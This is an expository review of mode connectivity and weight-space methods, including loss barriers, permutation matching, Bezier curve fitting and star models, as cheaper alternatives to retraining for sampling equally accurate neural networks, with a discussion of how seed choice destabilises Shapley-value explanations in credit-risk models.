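# Mode connectivity and weight perturbation as ways to sample the underspecification set of a neural network

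## What the underspecification set is and why one would sample it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. The network's held-out accuracy is the share of examples it gets right in a set not used for training. An integer called the random seed determines the starting weights and, usually, the order of the training examples. Training again with a different seed produces different weights but usually almost the same held-out accuracy.

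Two networks can be equally accurate and still compute different functions. They may give the same loan applicant different answers, or the same answer for different reasons. There is no reason to prefer one random seed to another. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on equally good models, uses the seed as an example of an arbitrary choice whose effect on the model a developer can usually judge only after training. The obvious way to measure that effect is to train many networks and compare them, but this takes a lot of compute. Research on the geometry of the loss has suggested two ways to get comparable networks with less compute. One can follow a path of low loss through weight space from one trained network to another (the existence of such paths is called mode connectivity), or one can slightly alter the weights of a trained network (weight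 perturbation). Whether either method can replace retraining depends on how retrained networks differ.

### Two sets of equally good models

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), distinguish two situations. In the first, the developer has fixed the training data, the type of model, the optimization method and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which training itself does not change), and only the random seed varies. The resulting models that are roughly equally accurate form the underspecification set. In the second, anything may vary, including the type of model, and the candidates need only perform about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the "Rashomon effect" in 2001, after Kurosawa's film about conflicting and equally plausible accounts of one event.

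The corresponding set has a formal definition, which Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, give in essentially this form:

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \varepsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models, $\hat{L}(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on the data, $\hat{f}$ is the model in the class with the lowest average loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. In earlier work, Fisher and colleagues measure the tolerance from a reference model chosen in advance. This version is often more usable for neural networks, since nobody can be sure of having found the best network in a class.

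The Rashomon set contains every setting of the weights that performs above a threshold, including settings that no training run would reach. The underspecification set contains the solutions that a training procedure produces, some kinds under many seeds and others under few. Brunet and colleagues draw the underspecification set as a subset of the Rashomon set, which is right only if runs that miss the threshold are excluded. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks and kept those within a tolerance of the best in the pool. On a dataset of spoken letters, networks that differed only in their initial weights averaged 86.2% accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so a tolerance of one point discards many of them.

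Studies also differ in what the seed controls. In the experiments of Brunet and colleagues, it sets the initial weights and the order of the mini-batches, the small groups of examples used for each training step. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, vary only the initial weights and keep the data in a fixed order. Apicella and colleagues tested whether this matters by separately varying the initial weights, the data order, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. On three tabular datasets, varying the initial weights produced the widest spread in accuracy and the most conflicting predictions, and varying everything at once gave similar results. So on tabular data, varying only the initial weights probably misses little of the variation.

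On two image datasets the three sources were harder to tell apart. Since the image experiments also used a different kind of network, one cannot say whether the data or the architecture made the difference. The conflicts themselves could be large there. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, up to about half of the test images received different labels from at least two networks in the same pool. (That measure can only rise as a pool grows, so it says more about a hundred networks than about any two.)

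### Equal on the test set, unequal elsewhere

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) did much to popularize the term underspecification. Its simplest example is a model of an epidemic, in which early infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Data from the first weeks determine only that difference. A disease with $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ grows at 0.3 per day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$. Models that fit the early data identically can forecast peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and which model the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting point.

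To look for the same thing in deep learning, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in small arbitrary choices such as the seed. They checked that the models performed similarly on ordinary test data, then gave them stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a property that the ordinary test does not measure. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. Average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points across the copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large.

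Image classifiers were already known to lose accuracy on corrupted images, on average, so the new finding is the spread across the fifty copies. If the training data had simply favored the wrong cue, all fifty should have failed alike. A developer could not have picked out the more robust copies beforehand, because accuracy on the ordinary test had no clear correlation with accuracy on the corrupted images.

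The copies also disagreed on individual images. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and to 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The ObjectNet figure partly reflects low accuracy, which was only 26%, because two models that are both wrong can choose different wrong labels. A permutation test is more informative. On the ordinary test set, the copies' accuracies varied about as much as they would if errors were distributed among them at random, but on ObjectNet they varied more than that, so some copies were systematically better than others. A larger model, pretrained on some 300 million images, showed the same pattern with smaller disagreements (6% and 25%).

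### Two senses of "explanation"

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 models performed about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human scores. The team then compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The resulting gender associations had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual share of women in each profession in some models, but only 0.3 in others. Training left open how much a model should use gender as a shortcut, so this depended on the seed.

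These models can be said to have different explanations for their scores, where "explanation" means either an attribution or a mechanism. An attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. For example, an applicant might learn that "number of existing credit lines" counted against her. When equally accurate models give different attributions for the same input, Brunet and colleagues call this explanatory multiplicity. A mechanism is the rule that the network has learned and applies to every input, and the gender shortcut is part of such a rule.

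*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) gives the second notion a testable form. It assumes that independent underlying factors, such as the object's shape and the background in a photograph, generate each input. An intervention changes one factor and leaves the rest alone, for instance by putting a cow on a beach. A network is invariant to the intervention if its average loss stays the same when the factor takes on random values. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. A classifier that recognizes cows by shape and one that recognizes them by grass may score equally well on ordinary photographs, since cows mostly stand on grass, but by this definition they have different mechanisms. The definition depends on which factors are listed, so two networks can count as similar when they differ only on a factor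 that was left out.

Neither sense determines the other. Two networks may both rely on shape while their attributions pick out different pixels along the animal's outline. Apicella and colleagues therefore treat low overlap between attributions as evidence that models associate a prediction with different features, but do not infer a difference in causal mechanism. Conversely, attributions for the available inputs can look similar in networks that behave differently once the inputs change. Which sense matters depends on the question. The rejected applicant wants to know about her own case, while a hospital about to install a new camera needs to know whether the network's rule will still work with it.

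*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) repeats an example from Anders and colleagues in which two credit models make the same prediction on every data point, but one model's predictions are explained by gender and the other's by income and tax payments. Comparing the models' predictions on those data would not reveal this difference.

### Attributions and how to compare them

The simplest attribution method is the input gradient, also called saliency. It is the derivative of the network's output with respect to each input feature, $\partial f / \partial x_k$, at a given input. A large positive value means that slightly increasing feature $k$ would raise the output steeply.

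Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, ask what happens when a feature is absent altogether. In the version that Brunet and colleagues use, the value of feature $k$ for input $x$ is

$$\phi_k(x; f) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{M} \setminus \{k\}} \binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1} \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[ f(u(x, R, S \cup \{k\})) - f(u(x, R, S)) \big]$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all $M$ features, and $u(x, R, S)$ is a composite input that takes the features in $S$ from the person's own data and the rest from a reference person $R$. Each term is the change in the output when feature $k$ switches from the reference value to the person's own, and the formula averages that change over all sets of other features already switched. Suppose a model has two features and predicts a default risk of 0.30 for the reference person, 0.50 with only the first feature switched, 0.40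 with only the second switched, and 0.80 with both. The first feature adds 0.20 when switched first and 0.40 when switched second, so its Shapley value is 0.30. The second feature adds 0.10 when switched first and 0.30 when switched second, so its Shapley value is 0.20, and the two values sum to the full rise from 0.30 to 0.80.

Two features need only four evaluations per reference person, but the number of subsets doubles with every feature added, so software usually estimates the sum from random samples. This sampling adds a second source of randomness, unrelated to the network. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran a common family of Shapley estimators on fixed models. For one applicant whom a credit model rejected with high confidence, the three most important features in one run were all different from those in another. Across several datasets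 and models, changing the model's seed generally caused more disagreement than changing the estimator's seed on small datasets, and less on large ones. Any study of how attributions vary between models therefore has to fix the estimator's random draws, or the estimator's noise will look like differences between the models. Brunet and colleagues did fix them, so two models that computed the same function would have received identical attributions.

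People who receive an attribution usually see only the few largest scores, and the usual agreement measures are likewise based on the top $k$ features by absolute size and the sign of each. Sign agreement is the fraction of the top $k$ that two attributions share with the same sign. Signed-set agreement is stricter. It is 1 if the two top-$k$ sets contain the same features with the same signs, in any order, and 0 otherwise. Brunet and colleagues report signed-set disagreement, which is one minus signed-set agreement. Sign contradiction is 1 if any feature in the top $k$ of either attribution has the opposite sign in the other.

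In their example of how these can differ, attribution A gives four features the scores 0.4, 0.7, −0.9 and −0.1, and attribution B gives them −0.5, 0.8, −0.7 and 0.3.

| Features compared | Top of A | Top of B | Sign agreement | Signed-set agreement | Sign contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | third (−) | second (+) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 2 | third (−), second (+) | second (+), third (−) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
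| Top 3 | third (−), second (+), first (+) | second (+), third (−), first (−) | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |

If each attribution lists only one feature, the two can disagree without contradicting each other, since both give the second feature a positive score and the third a negative one. If each lists three, they contradict each other because the first feature counts toward the outcome in A and against it in B.

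The abbreviation CDC is used for two opposite measures. Brunet and colleagues use it for sign contradiction, or "contradicting direction of contribution". Ley and colleagues adapted the measure and reversed it, so their CDC stands for "consistent direction of contribution". A high value is therefore bad under the first definition and good under the second.

### A hundred seeds and a thousand applicants

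Brunet and colleagues applied these measures to three public financial risk datasets, covering missed credit card payments, serious delinquency on loans, and car insurance claims. For each dataset, they tried 408 configurations of logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, picked the best on validation data, and trained it 100 times with different seeds. They then computed Shapley values for 1,000 held-out people under every model and compared all 4,950 pairs of models for each person. They did this twice, once with the average applicant as the reference and once with a sample of 100 people from the training data.

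The table gives the average percentage of model pairs that disagreed. The first number in each cell is with the average applicant as the reference, and the second is with the sample as the reference.

| Dataset | Top-3 signed sets disagree | Top-5 signed sets disagree | Top-3 sign contradiction | Top-5 sign contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 72.1 / 51.1 | 88.2 / 67.2 | 7.9 / 2.3 | 20.1 / 9.3 |
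| Give Me Some Credit | 54.1 / 35.6 | 63.3 / 47.1 | 3.4 / 2.4 | 13.5 / 10.4 |
| Safe Driver | 48.1 / 43.4 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 2.5 / 0.6 |

Changing the seed altered the top three reasons in 35.6% to 72.1% of comparisons. Decisions varied much less. With the threshold set to accept half the applicants, two models disagreed about a given person 4.35% to 12.7% of the time, a range that also covers sets of models with different configurations.

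Signed-set disagreement is a strict measure. It counts cases where the third and fourth features have nearly equal scores and trade places, which few applicants would mind. The contradictions are more serious. For the top five features, they occurred in roughly one in ten comparisons or more on two of the three datasets, and were rare on the third. The choice of reference also matters. On the credit card data, using the sample as the reference instead of the average applicant reduced top-3 disagreement by 21 points with no change to the models.

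Contradictions were much more common when more than the seed could vary. Brunet and colleagues also used the best 3% of models from their configuration search, 36 per dataset, as a rough approximation of a Rashomon set. The share of pairs with a top-3 contradiction ranged from 6.6% to 46.6% in these sets, compared with 0.2% to 7.9% in the underspecification sets. The comparison is imperfect because the models in the search were also trained on different random splits of the data. Still, it suggests that a sample of seeds, however large, can miss many of the conflicting explanations found among equally good models. In a separate analysis of linear models, Brunet and colleagues link sign reversals to correlated input features.

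One might hope to find the affected people without looking at attributions at all, by flagging those whose predictions are uncertain. Brunet and colleagues tested this with a standard measure of disagreement between the models' predicted probabilities:

$$H\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x;\theta_i)\Big] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big[f(x;\theta_i)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, which is highest for a probability near one half, and $\theta_i$ are the weights of model $i$. The expression is large when the individual models make confident but conflicting predictions. Its rank correlation with sign agreement was negligible on the credit card and driver data, between −0.17 and 0.23. On Give Me Some Credit it was weak to moderate, between −0.34 and −0.58, so uncertain predictions tended to have less stable attributions.

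Networks can agree on a prediction but differ in their explanations of it. The prediction is a function's value at one point, while an input gradient is its slope there and a Shapley value depends on its values at many other points. Functions can have the same value at a point but quite different slopes. In a toy problem with two input features, Brunet and colleagues kept the best six of 200 small networks and found points where the six agreed closely on the prediction but their gradients pointed in widely different directions. A lender that sent only its uncertain cases to a human reviewer would miss applicants for whom the networks agree on the prediction but not on the explanation.

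### The sampling problem

Anyone who wants to know how much an attribution depends on the seed therefore has to look at other models. Algorithms can enumerate the good models for sparse decision trees, but a neural network has continuous weights, and computing its exact Rashomon set is generally intractable. One has to sample the set instead, and with independent retraining every sample requires a full training run. Ley and colleagues trained 1,000 networks per dataset for their work on averaging models to stabilize attributions, and the design of Apicella and colleagues comes to 8,000 networks, but all of these networks were small. With larger models, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and pretrained BERT only five times.

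The number of networks one needs to sample depends on what one is looking for. Apicella and colleagues checked how well a pool of a given size estimates the fraction of runs that fall within tolerance of the best. The typical standard deviation of the estimate was 0.097 with 10 networks and 0.032 with 100. Falling within tolerance is a common property, and rarer ones are easier to miss. If one seed in a hundred yields a network with a different and worse mechanism, ten runs will miss it with probability $0.99^{10}$, about 90%, and a hundred runs will miss it 37% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues accordingly describe their retrained ensembles as a conservative indicator. Variation among the networks shows that the training recipe leaves something open, but it may do so even when the networks agree.

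Li, Deng and Barnard, in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, treat disagreement between attributions as a sampling problem and ask that a sampler return a small set of valid models whose attributions differ. This goal differs from reproducing the variation that comes from retraining with different random seeds. A sample selected for diversity can show an applicant that an equally good model would have given her other reasons, but not how likely she was to meet that model, which a sample of retrained networks can estimate at least roughly. Low-loss paths and weight perturbations both start from trained networks, so additional models take little compute, but they may turn out to be the same solutions with slightly different weights.

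## How low-loss paths between trained networks are found

Two networks with the same architecture have matching lists of weights, so one can average them weight by weight. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two trained networks, the mixtures $(1-t)\theta_A + t\theta_B$, with $t$ from 0 to 1, form a straight line between them in weight space. Each point on the line is a complete network that takes almost no compute to produce. The networks near the middle are usually too inaccurate to be useful, so one can't simply sample points along the line to get more networks as accurate as the endpoints.

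### The loss barrier

The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the value interpolated between the endpoints. Sonthalia, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, write it as

$$B(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{t \in [0,1]} \Big[ L\big((1-t)\theta_A + t\theta_B\big) - \big((1-t)L(\theta_A) + tL(\theta_B)\big) \Big]$$

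where $L(\theta)$ is the average loss of the network with weights $\theta$. Suppose the endpoints have losses of 0.10 and 0.20 and the midpoint has a loss of 0.95. The interpolated value at the midpoint is 0.15, so the barrier is at least 0.80. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is approximately zero.

The barrier between networks trained from different initial weights is usually large. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers and tested the networks on the line between them. Two copies of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, each misclassified about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Halfway between them the error was 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. The barrier can be small for small networks on easy tasks. For a simple network that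 reads handwritten digits, the error rose only from about 1.5% to 3.2%.

The usual explanation is that hidden units have no fixed order. The seventh unit in a layer of one network may respond to the same pattern as the fifty-second unit in the other. Averaging the networks weight by weight combines the two seventh units, which may respond to different patterns, and the resulting unit may respond to neither.

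### Two units that trade places

The effect is easiest to see in a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = a_1\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 x) + a_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_2 x), \qquad \mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(z, 0)$$

With input weights $w = (1, -1)$ and output weights $a = (1, 1)$, this network computes $|x|$. The first unit is active for positive inputs and the second for negative ones. Swapping the units gives $w = (-1, 1)$ and leaves the function unchanged. On the straight line between the two settings, the input weights are $(1-2t,\; 2t-1)$ and the output is $|1-2t|\cdot|x|$. At $t = 1/2$ both input weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every $x$. If the loss is the squared error and $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the loss at the midpoint is the average of $x^2$, which is 1/3. Both endpoints have zero loss, so the barrier is also 1/3.

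With two units, bending the path can halve the barrier but not remove it. Since $w_1$ has to get from 1 to −1, it must be 0 at some point, and there the first unit contributes nothing. The second unit can handle inputs on only one side of zero, so the output is 0 on the other side and the loss is at least 1/6, half the barrier on the straight path.

A spare third unit makes a zero-loss path possible. It starts with an output weight of 0, so it has no effect, and an input weight of 1, so it copies the first unit. A straight line connects each row of the table below to the next.

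| Step | What changes | $w$ | $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (1, −1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 1 | Unit 3 takes over from unit 1 | (1, −1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| 2 | Unit 1, now idle, changes its input weight | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| 3 | Unit 1 takes over from unit 2 | (−1, −1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 4 | Unit 2, now idle, changes its input weight | (−1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 5 | Unit 2 takes over from unit 3 | (−1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |

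In steps 1, 3 and 5, the two units involved have the same input weight and their output weights always sum to 1, so their combined output stays constant. In steps 2 and 4, the unit that changes has an output weight of 0. The loss is therefore zero along the whole path, and by the end the first two units have swapped weights.

Every model on this path computes $|x|$, so a thousand models sampled from it would have different weights but the same predictions and attributions. A low-loss path is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the sampled models compute different functions.

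Garipov and colleagues describe another uninformative path, for relu networks without normalization layers. Multiplying all the weights of a network with $n$ layers by $t$, and the bias in each layer $i$ by $t^i$, multiplies the outputs by $t^n$, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged for every $t$ above 0. Any two such networks can therefore be connected by shrinking one to zero and growing the other back from zero. This path loses no accuracy except at zero itself, although the training loss rises a great deal along it. The networks on the curves that Garipov and colleagues find by training, however, make different predictions from the networks at the endpoints.

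The third unit also suggests why larger networks should be easier to connect. Garipov and colleagues varied the width of the last layers of a small convolutional network and found that with more units, the connecting curve was shorter and its worst loss was closer to that of the endpoints. According to Sonthalia and colleagues, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2019) explained mode connectivity partly by dropout stability, which means that a network has more units than it needs and still works well after losing some of them.

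### When a straight line is enough

Networks that share the beginning of their training often have no barrier between them. Frankle and colleagues showed this in 2020 with an experiment that *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats. Several copies of a network are trained on the same examples in the same order up to epoch $k$ (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and then each in its own order. If $k$ is large enough, straight lines of low loss connect the finished copies. The $k$ required can be small compared with the full length of training.

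The low-loss region can extend beyond the lines between pairs. In 2022, Yunis and colleagues found low loss throughout the convex hull of several such endpoints, meaning at every weighted average of them. This work forms a chapter of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026).

Producing several models from shared early training takes less compute than training each from scratch, because only the later part of each run is repeated. But the copies have the same initial weights, and Apicella and colleagues found that, on tabular data, varying the initial weights produced the most conflicting predictions. The copies therefore probably cover less of the underspecification set than independently retrained models do.

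For networks with nothing in common but the recipe, one can try to put the units in matching order first. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that this is all that separates them. In their view, if a network is wide enough, one can almost always reorder the units of one trained copy so that a straight line of low loss connects it to another. Git Re-Basin, by Ainsworth and colleagues (2022), includes a method called weight matching that looks for such an order without using any data. For a network with one hidden layer, it seeks the permutation $P$ that maximizes

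$$\langle W^A, P W^B \rangle + \langle V^A, V^B P^{\top} \rangle$$

where $W$ holds the weights into the hidden units, $V$ holds the weights out of them, and the angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the results. In the two-unit example, the score is −2 + 2 = 0 with the units as they stand and 2 + 2 = 4 after a swap. The method therefore swaps them, which makes the two networks identical.

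Finding the best order for one layer's units is a standard assignment problem that a computer can solve exactly. With several layers, the problem is much harder because reordering one layer also rearranges the weights into the next. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that the usual approximation is to solve for one layer while holding its neighbors fixed, and to repeat this for each layer in turn.

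Reordering neurons leaves the function of each endpoint unchanged, so any new models must come from the line between them. The evidence that this line has low loss is mixed. Sonthalia and colleagues report in their review that Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between two very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, but not between narrower ones, and that the problem was worse for deeper networks and harder datasets. Other groups found substantial barriers for VGG networks, and larger barriers after training with the Adam optimizer.

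Sonthalia and colleagues measured average loss barriers of 0.38 on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100 between matched copies of ResNet-18. For comparison, assigning equal probability to all classes gives a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. These barriers mean that practitioners cannot rely on matching for networks of ordinary width. They do not refute the conjecture, because no practical algorithm is sure to find the best order of neurons.

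### Fitting a curve

Garipov and colleagues leave the units in place and bend the path. Their procedure fits a curve $\phi_\theta(t)$ whose ends are two trained networks, $\hat{w}_1$ and $\hat{w}_2$, and whose shape depends on a third set of weights, $\theta$, the control point. They mostly use two kinds of curve. One is the quadratic Bezier curve,

$$\phi_\theta(t) = 2t(1-t)\,\theta + (1-t)^2\,\hat{w}_1 + t^2\,\hat{w}_2$$

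and the other is a chain of two straight segments, from $\hat{w}_1$ to $\theta$ and from $\theta$ to $\hat{w}_2$. The chain passes through $\theta$, whereas the Bezier curve only bends toward it. At $t = 1/2$ the Bezier curve is at $\tfrac14\hat{w}_1 + \tfrac12\theta + \tfrac14\hat{w}_2$.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train two networks from different random initial weights and keep them fixed from then on.
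2. Place $\theta$ at the midpoint of the straight line between them.
3. For each mini-batch of training examples, draw a random $t$ between 0 and 1 and compute the weights $\phi_\theta(t)$.
4. Run the mini-batch through the network with those weights, and change $\theta$ by a gradient step that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss stops falling.
6. Choose values of $t$ and read off the networks $\phi_\theta(t)$.

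Together, the gradient steps minimize the average loss over $t$,

$$\ell(\theta) = \int_0^1 L(\phi_\theta(t))\,dt$$

On the Bezier curve, the gradient for $\theta$ is the network's ordinary gradient multiplied by $2t(1-t)$, so values of $t$ drawn near the middle affect $\theta$ most and those near the ends have almost no effect. Averaging the loss evenly over $t$ differs slightly from averaging it evenly over the curve's length, because equal steps in $t$ can cover unequal distances. The average over length would be the more natural target, but its gradient is generally intractable. In the experiments, the two averages were nearly equal.

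Networks with batch normalization rescale the output of each layer by its mean and standard deviation, and at test time they use values collected during training. A network taken from a point on a curve has no such values, so before using it one must compute them by passing the training data through the network once.

The table shows the percentage test error at the endpoints and at the worst point of each path in Garipov and colleagues' experiments.

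| Data and network | Endpoints | Straight line | Bezier curve | Chain with one bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 6.9–7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-158 | 5.6–5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 4.5–4.6 | 66.6 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 29.4–29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

Most of the curves stay within about two points of the endpoints' test error. The chain for the Wide ResNet, however, has zero training error along its whole length but more than twice the endpoints' test error at its worst point. The fitting procedure uses only the training data, so one has to check the held-out accuracy of every network taken from a curve.

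Such a network is also not strictly a member of the underspecification set, because no run of the original training recipe produced it. It belongs to the Rashomon set if its loss is within the tolerance, whether or not it resembles a network that another seed would have produced.

Garipov and colleagues report that an epoch of curve fitting usually takes less than 50% longer than an epoch of ordinary training. If the curve needs as many epochs as a network does, training the two endpoints and the curve takes at most about as long as three and a half ordinary training runs. Each further model taken from the curve requires one pass over the training data if the network uses batch normalization, and none otherwise. More than one curve can connect the same two endpoints. Two chains fitted between the same VGG-16 networks, with different seeds for the fitting, had bends 29.6 units apart in weight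 space, compared with 50 units between the endpoints.

### Doubts about reliability

Draxler and colleagues independently found low-loss curves in the same year. Their method, AutoNEB, adapts the nudged elastic band technique from quantum chemistry. AutoNEB starts from the straight line between the two networks, inserts intermediate points, and moves them by gradient steps until the loss along the path is low.

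Neither method worked reliably for Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2026). They ran AutoNEB four times with a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, using the original code and settings. The highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.52 to 1.65, compared with about 0.01 for a trained network and about 2.3 for an untrained one. The original AutoNEB paper reported 0.03 for the same kind of network, but also said that a run could fail.

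The complaint about the curve-fitting method is that its public code uses the same random seed by default, so a user who follows the instructions will train two networks from identical initial weights, and these end up close together. Tian and colleagues changed the seed and fitted a curve between two independent VGG-16 networks. The training loss at the worst point on the curve was above 1.15. They conclude that the method cannot connect independent networks.

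One pair is limited evidence for that conclusion. The default seed is in a PyTorch script, but the 2018 paper describes TensorFlow experiments with different random initial weights, so the published results may well be unaffected. Anyone who uses the public code should still set the seed by hand and check that the endpoints are far apart.

Tian and colleagues propose a method that goes from one network to the other a few layers at a time. It moves these layers' weights a small fraction of the way toward the target network, then rescales them to their original variance. Without the rescaling, the weights would shrink, because the average of two uncorrelated sets of weights has half their variance. The two-unit network is an extreme case, in which the weights shrink to zero. The method then trains the network on a few batches until the loss is back below a threshold, rescales again, and repeats.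 It adds layers in order from input to output.

The method worked consistently for at least ten pairs of endpoints on each of three main architectures, one of them a small transformer. It also worked in a smaller set of trials on several newer convolutional networks, such as EfficientNet and MobileNet. The method can also connect networks trained with different learning rates and regularization by first moving a network toward the origin of weight space.

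This is stronger evidence that independent networks are connected than the earlier work provided, but the method doesn't save compute. Finding the path for ResNet-18 took 21 hours on an H100, a fast data-center chip, and the equivalent of at least 3,584 epochs, whereas training each endpoint took 30. The same compute would have trained more than a hundred networks from scratch. The test loss of the ResNet-18 networks also rose along the path, while their training loss stayed low.

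### One model connected to many

The bend in a curve connecting two networks works only for that pair, and Sonthalia and colleagues ask whether a single bend could work for all pairs. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. It is a star domain if it contains at least one point, called a star point, whose straight lines to all other points stay inside the set. Entezari and colleagues in effect conjecture that trained networks form a convex set once reordering units is allowed. Sonthalia and colleagues conjecture that narrower networks form only a star domain, so that a straight line without a barrier connects at least one "star model" to every other solution, again after reordering.

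The search for a star model starts with up to 50 source networks trained with different seeds. The algorithm then trains one more network, $\theta$. At each step, it picks a source network and a value of $t$ at random, computes the loss of the mixture, and updates only $\theta$. At the start of each epoch, it reorders the units of every source network to match $\theta$. This is much like fitting a chain with one bend, except that all the chains share the bend.

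On CIFAR-10, the resulting model had essentially no barrier to any of its 50 source networks. Any two of these networks, if their units are in matching order, can therefore be joined by two straight segments that meet at this model, with essentially no rise in training loss. This makes it more plausible that simple curves between independent networks exist, regardless of the faults in the public code for finding them.

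A star model should also connect to networks that were not used to train it. The table lists the training losses and the average barriers. The main experiments used five held-out networks.

| Data and network | Loss, ordinary network | Loss, star model | Barrier, two ordinary networks | Barrier, star and held-out network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
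| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 1.28 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 2.91 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.006 | 0.635 | 6.92 | 3.74 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.711 | 1.380 | 5.95 | 2.79 |

The barriers to held-out networks are much lower than those between ordinary networks, but only the first of them is close to zero. On ImageNet the star model has almost twice the loss of an ordinary network, so it is hardly a solution itself. Sonthalia and colleagues point out that the barriers were still falling when the experiments stopped at 50 source networks, and that better matching might lower them further. They prove a version of the conjecture only for two-layer linear networks with a single input. So far the evidence shows that some networks are much better connected than most, which is weaker than the conjecture.

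A star model does little to avoid retraining, because the algorithm that finds it starts from many independently trained networks. Someone who already has those networks can get more models from the lines between the star model and each network.

### Transformers and models that do not classify

Reordering units is not enough for transformers, the architecture behind large language models, because their weights can also change in other ways without changing the network's function. The layers of a transformer read from and write to a shared vector called the residual stream. Once the normalization layers are suitably rewritten, one can rotate this vector throughout the network and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it. Two transformers may therefore differ by a rotation, which no reordering can correct. Within each attention head, one can also multiply the query weights by any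 invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the key weights.

Theus and colleagues start from weight matching and then adjust the rotation and order of the units by gradient descent to lower the loss of networks near the middle of the line between the two trained networks. For small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.69 with no alignment, 0.45 when they learned only permutations, and 0.00 when they also learned a rotation. For two small GPT-2-type language models, the barrier fell from 4.35 to 0.41.

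*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extends this to larger models by transforming both endpoints and including the symmetries inside attention heads. For Pythia, a family of open language models, the method lowered the barrier from 6.28 to 0.18 at 160 million parameters and from 4.60 to 0.23 at one billion. Weight matching alone hardly helped, with barriers of 6.04 and 4.75.

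The smaller model's barrier of 0.18, which Li and Shen describe as near-zero, means a perplexity about 20% higher than the endpoints would suggest (perplexity is the exponential of the loss). That is too much for a strict Rashomon tolerance. A large vision transformer still had a barrier of 0.66 on ImageNet. Size does not seem to be the obstacle, since the barrier was still low for Pythia at 6.9 billion parameters. It was significantly higher for OLMo-7B, another open language model of about the same size. Possible reasons for the difference include training data and initialization.

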